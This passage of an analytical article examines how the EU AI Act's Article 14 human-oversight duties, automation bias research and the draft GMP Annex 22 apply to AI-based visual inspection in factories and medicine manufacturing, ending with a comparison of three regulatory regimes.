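The overseer has to **interpret** the output correctly, taking into account the tools available. For an anomaly score, this means at least knowing that the number is not a probability or a length. Heat maps are an obvious tool, but the article sets no standard for them, and some are no more faithful than a random order of pixels. The word "correctly" arguably fills this gap, since a person who trusts a misleading map has not interpreted the output correctly. On that reading, a provider would have to test its heat maps before offering them.

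The overseer must be able to override the system by disregarding or reversing its output in any particular situation. This is easy for rejected parts, but accepted parts usually leave before anyone has looked at them. An override button on a screen that shows only rejects would let the overseer reverse rejections but not acceptances, which is half the power the article describes. To cover acceptances as well, a plant could hold each lot until someone has checked a sample of the accepted parts, and block the lot if the sample is bad.

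The overseer must be able to interrupt the system and bring it to a halt in a safe state, as *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) also notes. If the camera stops while the conveyor keeps running, every part passes uninspected, so the safe state is a stopped line or a closed gate. The overseer can stop the line without understanding the system's learned rule. But stopping it is expensive, so the overseer needs evidence good enough to justify the cost, which again raises the problem of understanding the rule.

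None of the five duties in Article 14 gives the overseer the power to change the rule a model has learned, so a plant that bought a finished model may still depend on its supplier for a correction. Other articles add requirements for high-risk systems on data, documentation, record-keeping, accuracy and robustness.

### A bias with a name but no clear remedy

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine the duty to stay aware of automation bias. As far as they know, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. The article names no other bias, although people are also prone to the opposite one, algorithm aversion, and distrust an algorithm even when it is more accurate than a person.

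Their main objection is that the Act requires providers to enable awareness of the bias but does not directly require anyone to reduce it. A provider might technically comply by adding a warning to the manual. Awareness may also be the wrong goal, since a lighter workload can reduce the bias without making anyone more aware of it.

The duty also falls only on the provider, which controls the screen and the instructions. Workload, training and working conditions matter as well, and the deployer controls those. Laux and Ruschemeier think Article 26 can be read as giving deployers a matching duty, though its text does not mention the bias.

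It is also hard to prove that a person deferred to the machine. A single wrong decision rarely shows this, because people make mistakes unaided too. Re-running the situation as an experiment would usually be too expensive, so a court would have to rely on expert witnesses, who might look at training records or at how quickly the overseer clicked. People also often disagree about what the correct decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier use the example of hiring, where people can disagree about whether a selection was fair even when they agree on the numbers.

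The last two objections are much weaker in a factory. An inspector makes the same kind of decision thousands of times, and many defects have a right answer that someone can measure. A plant could slip in parts of known quality, show the inspector a wrong verdict on some of them, and count how often the inspector accepts it. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that such a test might be the gold standard, but doubt that legislators would want to require it for every high-risk system. For inspection, it would require little beyond the seeded defects that a careful plant already uses.

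They also worry that if the law penalises following a wrong verdict but not overruling a right one, providers will have an incentive to encourage distrust. This concern applies fully to factories. The Siemens workers who saw only a score made nearly all their mistakes by overruling it when it was right.

Article 14 requires human oversight to be effective, so Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider should have to check whether its oversight measures work. They also want the technical standards to refer to current research on automation bias. The Omnibus did not change Article 14, so their argument still applies.

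Article 14 does not apply to inspection systems outside the high-risk class. The main remaining requirement is Article 4, on AI literacy, which the Omnibus relaxed. Companies must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee any particular level of it.

### Draft Annex 22 on medicines

The draft Annex 22 to the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice for medicines takes a different approach. The European Commission published this proposed annex on AI in July 2025, in parallel with PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates. It covers learned models in critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, whether or not the model is part of a product. A camera that looks for cracks and particles in vials is therefore clearly within its scope.

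The draft first requires a static model for critical uses. A memory bank that stores every accepted vial would not qualify, but one that engineers update and retest under change control could.

The model also has to be deterministic, giving the same output whenever it receives the same input. That output can still be a probability. A frozen network that always gives a certain photograph a 0.87 probability of "crack" is deterministic, but an inspection agent that writes a new checking program each time may not be. The draft excludes generative AI and large language models from critical uses.

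Manufacturers then have to show that the model works. The test data must cover the full range of what the model will inspect, including rare variations, and the labels need checking, for example by several experts independently. The draft advises against generating test data artificially unless the manufacturer can fully justify it. This advice would cover a computer-drawn crack, but presumably not a vial that a technician has physically cracked.

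The acceptance criteria must be at least as strict as the performance of the process that the model replaces. A manufacturer must therefore find out how good its present inspection is, which many have never measured. The worse that inspection is, the easier the criteria are to meet. If the human inspectors miss 23% of defects, as at IBM, a network that catches 12 out of 12 defective vials has shown with 95% confidence that it misses fewer. If they miss 7%, it must catch 42 out of 42. Unless the manufacturer sets a separate limit for each type of error, "at least as strict" also doesn't settle whether to accept a network that misses fewer cracks than the inspectors but rejects more good vials.

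The draft is more specific than the AI Act about explanation. During testing, the system should record which features of the image contributed to each verdict, using heat maps or similar methods where they apply, and somebody should review those features before approving the results. Such a review could reveal that a network recognises defective vials by the tray they were photographed on. But the review is reliable only if the maps show what the network actually used, and the draft does not require a deletion test or any other way of checking this. A reviewer might therefore approve a flawed network because the red patch on the map happens to lie on the crack, or reject a sound one because it doesn't.

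The system should also log a confidence score for each verdict where possible. The manufacturer should set a threshold below which the model does not decide, though wrong verdicts with high confidence scores would still get through.

The draft allows a manufacturer to test a model less thoroughly if a human operator makes the final decision, but the manufacturer must then describe the operator's responsibility and monitor the operator's performance, as for any other manual task. Depending on the risk, the operator may have to review every output. Telling the operator about automation bias would not be enough to meet the monitoring requirement.

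### Banning types of model or judging the risk

The consultation on the draft closed in October 2025, and the European Medicines Agency held a workshop on June 30 and July 1, 2026. A central dispute is whether the rules should exclude whole types of model or let manufacturers justify each use based on its risk.

A ban on models that keep learning after deployment is easy to enforce. An inspector visiting a plant can check that the weights are frozen, and can repeat a test and expect the same result. If the model changes every night, last month's test results are for an older version.

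The argument against a ban is that a model's type doesn't reliably show how dangerous it is. A ban would allow a frozen network that relies on a shortcut but exclude a model that learns in service, even if that model had to pass a test on a fixed set of borderline vials before every shift. A ban written in 2025 may also exclude methods that later turn out to be safe. Judging systems by risk avoids both problems, but it requires inspectors who can evaluate the manufacturer's reasoning, and it lets the manufacturer argue that its own use is harmless.

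The ban would affect visual inspection less than the dispute suggests, because frozen networks already do most of this work. A manufacturer can retrain a frozen network offline and test the new version before using it. The ban would mainly affect newer agents and language models, whose inspection results have so far been unimpressive. The text is still a draft, and the final version may treat these systems differently.

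### Understanding, measurement or a person

| | AI Act, for high-risk systems | Draft Annex 22 | ISO 13485, as Zanon Diaz and colleagues describe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover factory inspection? | Probably seldom | Yes, where it is critical to a medicine | Yes, for medical devices |
| Understanding | Capacities, limitations and output | Features behind the test verdicts | Objective acceptance criteria, but not how the software applies them |
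| Measured performance | Accuracy and robustness, in a separate article | At least as good as the process replaced | Validation before use and after changes |
| A person | Always, with power to override and stop | Only if the manufacturer relies on one | Not if the manufacturer has validated the process |

Of the three regimes, only the AI Act requires a person to be involved, and it is the least likely to apply to a production line. It was written for decisions about people as well as for products, and a job applicant who is rejected has an interest in a human decision that does not arise when a vial is rejected. The two manufacturing regimes treat human inspection as one possible way to catch defects, to be used if it works.

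For inspection, the manufacturing approach fits the evidence better, because a plant can measure a miss rate but can't easily establish whether someone understands a network. But measurement covers only the conditions tested, and a rule that ends with validation makes nobody responsible for noticing when production conditions no longer match them. Article 14 does assign that responsibility, through its duty to monitor for unexpected performance. A device maker could adopt that duty now, before anyone decides whether its cameras are high-risk. If they are, the Commission may still relax some of the Act's requirements where device law already gives equal protection, and it has until August 2, 2027 to specify which.
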